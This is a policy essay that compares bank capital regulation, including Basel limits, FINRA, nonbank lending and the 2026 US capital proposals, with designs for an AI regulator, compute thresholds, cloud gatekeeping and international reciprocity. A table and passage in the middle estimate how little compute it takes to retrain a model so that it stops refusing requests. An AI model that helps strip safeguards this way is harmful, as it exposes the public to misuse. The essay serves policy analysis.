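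Thomas's later article proposes compulsory membership for any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations. The supervising agency would control that threshold, because existing members would want to set it to suit themselves. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three. Members' models would have to pass safety tests before deployment, even for internal use only, which would close one of the largest gaps in today's laws. A company whose models all stayed below the threshold would still be outside unless officials designated it.

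Critics fear that the members would control the regulator. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a newsletter article, points out that brokers pay for FINRA. It cites the law professor Andrew Tuch, who read every FINRA disciplinary case from 2008 to 2013 and found that it had sanctioned only eighteen investment bankers, none for advising on a public merger or a registered share offering. An AI body would have perhaps a dozen members, each far more powerful than a typical broker. Thomas would reduce the members' financial influence by charging companies that supply computing power instead.

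American constitutional law adds another difficulty because a private body cannot make binding rules without government approval, and a president can now remove the heads of supervising agencies at will. Thomas relies on the body's independent board to resist political pressure. The Cato Institute describes a version in which accredited evaluators test models and a federal agency makes the final decision on whether to keep one off the market.

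The government has already intervened without an industry-run regulator. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to disable it, then lifted them after informal negotiations. An industry-run regulator would be more predictable. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Tabassi and Duffy call such a regulator a potentially reasonable answer to a coordination problem, but think the choice of institution "was never the hard part". FINRA enforces rules against familiar kinds of misconduct, whereas an AI regulator would first have to work out which tests show that a model is safe.

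### Using regulated firms as the gate

Many nonbanks borrow from banks, so a regulator can influence them through the banks it supervises. Under the Basel rules, an internationally active bank can't lend more than 25% of its core capital to one borrower or connected group. This stops a single fund from ruining a bank, but it doesn't limit lending to nonbanks as a whole. A bank with $10bn of core capital could lend $2bn to each of twenty unconnected funds, for a total of $40bn, or four times its core capital.

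Banks' own caution may restrain nonbanks more than the rule does. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress in June that bank lending to nonbanks had grown rapidly, but that banks had tightened their terms because they worried about underwriting and collateral (Bowman (2026), in *Supervision and regulation*). Banks have good reason to vet nonbank borrowers when their own money is at risk, though JPMorgan's loss on Tricolor shows that they can still miss a problem.

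Cloud companies and chip suppliers could do the same job for AI. How well depends on the size of the task, as the following calculation shows for chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

| Task | Operations | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model at California's threshold | 10^26 | About 32,000 chips for 90 days |
| Retrain the earlier 500-billion-parameter model to stop refusing requests | 3 × 10^19 | The equivalent of one chip for 21 hours |

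A cloud company could hardly overlook a customer who rented 32,000 chips for three months. But a customer who rented far fewer to remove a finished model's safeguards would look like thousands of others, and the company would have no reason to notice. Checks by cloud companies are therefore a good way to find large training runs but a poor way to stop people from removing safeguards.

Unlike a bank, a cloud company earns money from a dangerous customer and bears little of the harm, so the law would have to use penalties to give it a reason to check its customers. The law would also have to make cloud companies verify their largest customers' identities and report their use to one agency. Otherwise, a developer could split a training run between two providers and look small to both. A developer that owned its chips would avoid these checks, so chip suppliers would have to report large sales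 too.

Thomas would also use the gate for existing foreign models. Cloud hosts and resellers could not offer a closed foreign model until the regulator had certified it. The government would keep a register of open-weight models that had passed its tests, and a company that deployed one would have to attest that it had not weakened the model's safeguards.

This would cover Airbnb and DoorDash, which run Chinese models openly and have a lot to lose from making a false statement, but not the hackers who attacked South Korean banks. Thomas acknowledges that the rules would work better for businesses than for individuals, but businesses account for most use. The remedy would do more to keep competition fair among legitimate companies than to stop deliberate misuse.

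### Reciprocity and access to markets

Basel III closed part of the gap that had let foreign branches in London escape British capital requirements. A country can now require an extra "countercyclical" buffer, normally up to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, when lending grows dangerously fast. Other countries' supervisors must then apply it to their own banks' loans in that country. Suppose Britain sets a 2% buffer, Germany sets none, and a German bank makes a quarter of its loans in Britain and the rest at home. The German supervisor raises the bank's overall requirement by 0.5 percentage points, so the buffer gives the bank's London branch no advantage over British banks.

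The arrangement removes the incentive to lend through a branch, but only for this one buffer. It doesn't automatically cover the requirements that a regulator sets for individual banks, which caused the leak in the British study, and it doesn't apply to nonbanks.

Google has proposed an AI arrangement also called reciprocity. Each country would test its own developers' models and accept other countries' approvals. The effect could be the opposite of the banking rule, because the country where a model is sold would accept the home country's standard instead of imposing its own on foreign developers. If American tests took eight weeks and another country's took two, that country's developers could enter the American market six weeks sooner. Mutual recognition is safe only if the countries first agree on a common standard and check that everyone applies it.

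Governments could use access to their markets to get such a standard, as the United States and Britain did in 1987. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify countries, not companies, for their oversight of AI. Participating countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries chips and other inputs. A government would then have a reason to adopt the standard even if its own developers objected.

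The export half of this plan looks more workable than the import half, because few companies make advanced chips, while a customs officer can't tell whether an exporter used an uncertified model to design a product. The plan would also need enough large economies to take part. Mehta thinks agreement between the United States, the EU and a third major jurisdiction would help a lot. China would be the most valuable third member because its developers are closest to the American frontier, but it may also be the hardest to persuade. Another concern, raised on a Lawfare podcast, is that even US allies may not want an American, industry-funded body to set international standards.

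### Watching what the rule doesn't cover

The FSB's yearly count of nonbank assets lets regulators watch firms they have no power over. It covers 29 jurisdictions with more than 90% of the world's economic output. The 2025 edition, the fifteenth, was the first to collect detailed figures on how different kinds of nonbank borrow from other financial firms and markets. Regulators can use the count to decide where to look for leaks, but it doesn't stop them, and data are missing for much of private credit.

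The Basel Committee also reviews whether its members' rules match the agreed standards. In 2014 it found the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade, and the United States "largely compliant". Several countries corrected their rules during their reviews. But the EU kept its lower requirements for loans to small businesses and for some derivatives. Review works well for mistakes and minor differences, but less well when a government has chosen to favour its own banks or borrowers.

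AI monitoring would have to be much faster than the FSB's. The FSB published its figures for the end of 2024 in December 2025, almost a year later, but an open-weight model can match Mythos Preview's cyberattack skills within five months.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already assesses foreign models as well as American ones. Anyone can test an open-weight model without its developer's permission, so such testing is one of the cheapest remedies, and governments could expand it at once. Unreleased models are harder to monitor because officials need a legal right of access. Mehta proposes a public dashboard to track which countries have adopted the common baseline.

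### Lowering the floor to win lending back

On March 19, 2026, US bank regulators published three proposals that would together reduce capital requirements. According to the OCC's *Agencies Request Comment on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), one would revise the rules for the largest banks, one would lower risk weights for most others, and one would change the surcharge on the largest and most complex banks. Banking Dive reports that two earlier proposals under Barr, Bowman's predecessor, would have raised the biggest banks' requirements, the first by 19% and the second by 9%.

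Bowman (2026) wants to return mortgage lending to banks. *Revitalizing Bank Mortgage Lending, One Step with Basel* reports that banks made about 60% of American mortgages in 2008 and 35% in 2023. Their share of servicing, the work of collecting payments, fell from about 95% to 45%. The 2008 lending figure was somewhat high because several large nonbanks had just gone out of business. Still, Bowman's concern about safety is reasonable, since regulators have fewer tools to keep servicing going when a nonbank fails. Borrowers with nonbank servicers were also less likely to get their payments postponed during the Covid-19 pandemic.

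The proposals would base the risk weight of a mortgage on the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. For $100m of ordinary home loans that now have a 50% weight, the capital needed at 8% would change as follows:

| Loan as a share of the home's value | Now | Most banks | Largest banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | $4.0m | $2.0m | $1.6m |
| 60% to 80% | $4.0m | $2.8m | $2.4m |
| 80% to 90% | $4.0m | $3.6m | $3.2m |

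The largest banks would also need capital for operational risk, such as fraud and system failures. Banks must currently deduct mortgage servicing rights above a set limit from their capital. The proposals would replace that deduction with a 250% risk weight, so $10m of rights above the limit would need $2m of capital rather than $10m.

The effect on mortgage rates would probably be small. If shareholders want a return ten percentage points higher than lenders do, as in the earlier funding example, cutting the requirement from $4m to $2.8m saves a bank 0.12 percentage points a year. The change for servicing rights could matter more, because banks sell many of their mortgages and keep the servicing. Buchak and colleagues listed the harsher treatment of those rights as one cause of nonbanks' growth. Bowman concedes that capital rules are only a small part of the problem.

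Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) cites the regulators' estimate that lower capital requirements for mortgages could give regional and community banks up to $643bn of extra lending capacity. Banks may not use all of it, because they could also pay the freed capital out to shareholders. Kress notes that the largest banks bought back a record $33bn of shares in the first quarter of 2026.

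### The objections to the 2026 proposals

The proposals go well beyond mortgages. The estimates below come from Mayer Brown and from ABA Banking Journal (2026), a bankers' association publication:

| Banks | Change in required core equity from the proposals | Including stress-test changes |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | −2.4% | −4.8% |
| Large regional | −3.0% | −5.2% |
| Smaller | −7.8% | −7.8% |

For the largest banks, the whole reduction in the first column comes from the lower surcharge, which has little to do with mortgages. Barr, the only member of the Federal Reserve's board to vote against the proposals, values the surcharge cut at $33bn and sees no justification for it. Jerome Powell, the chair at the time, supported the proposals and said they would preserve the overall level of the largest banks' core requirements, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

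Barr also counts more than 20 material departures from Basel III that lower requirements, and fears a "race to the bottom" if other countries lower theirs in response. Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund (2026), a campaign group, objects to the timing because banks are increasingly exposed to nonbanks and investors are losing confidence in private credit.

Kress disputes the claim that high capital requirements drive lending out of banks. Banks' share of all credit to American households and businesses rose between 2011 and 2016, while regulators were raising requirements. This is good evidence against the claim that capital rules shrank banking as a whole, but it doesn't rule out leaks in particular markets, and the studies of company loans and mortgages found such leaks in those same years.

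Kress's other argument is stronger. Moving risk from a heavily indebted bank to a nonbank with more capital may make the system safer. If the nonbank is dangerous, regulators can extend the rules to it without changing banks' capital requirements. Srinivasan and Huther, writing in the journal of the bankers' association, see the growth of private credit as an unintended result of higher bank requirements. But private credit funds' high capital ratios weaken the case that every loan would be safer back in a bank.

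The proposals may also increase the risks that banks take through nonbanks. Many loans to private credit funds qualify as securitisations, for which the minimum risk weight would fall from 20% to 15%. A bank would then need $1.2m of capital for a $100m loan instead of $1.6m. On the earlier figures, its income before costs and losses would rise from $1.66 to $2.21 per dollar of capital. A direct loan to a medium-sized company earned $0.81 per dollar, and its risk weight would have to fall from 100% to about 37% to match that return.

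Volkova (2026) reports similar warnings from experts in *Proposed bank capital rules could deepen private credit ties*. Simpson Thacher also expects the relief to help banks finance private funds, according to its note for asset managers. A policy meant to bring lending back to banks could therefore lead them to fund more of it indirectly, through private funds.

The main rules were not yet final at the start of December 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) completed the related stress-test changes on September 30. On December 1, Bowman told Congress that the board should finalise the capital rules for larger banks that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*, Reuters).

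### What the same argument would mean for AI

Applied to AI, Bowman's argument would be that strict safety rules push work towards small developers, open-weight models and foreign companies, so legislators should ease the rules for the developers they can supervise. This argument holds only if the rules caused the move and easing them would reverse it. American companies chose Chinese models mainly because they were cheap and adaptable, and repealing a light disclosure law would not change the models' price or adaptability. Even if a future rule pushed users to open-weight models, they could keep using their copies after legislators eased it.

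A narrower version of the argument is sound. Lower risk weights for small mortgages on valuable homes make sense because those loans are safer. An AI regulator could similarly drop duties that take time and reveal little. A developer that spent eight weeks testing a model might need only a one-week check to release a slightly improved version. The shorter check would reduce the incentive to avoid the rule without lowering the standard for a new and more dangerous model.

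A general cut in requirements to match weaker rivals is much riskier. Anthropic made a similar cut early in 2026, when it gave up a safety guarantee for new models. Thomas quotes the company as saying it saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". That guarantee was voluntary and bound only one company. A government that lowered a legal floor for the same reason would give every other government an excuse to do the same, which is what Barr fears will happen to bank capital.
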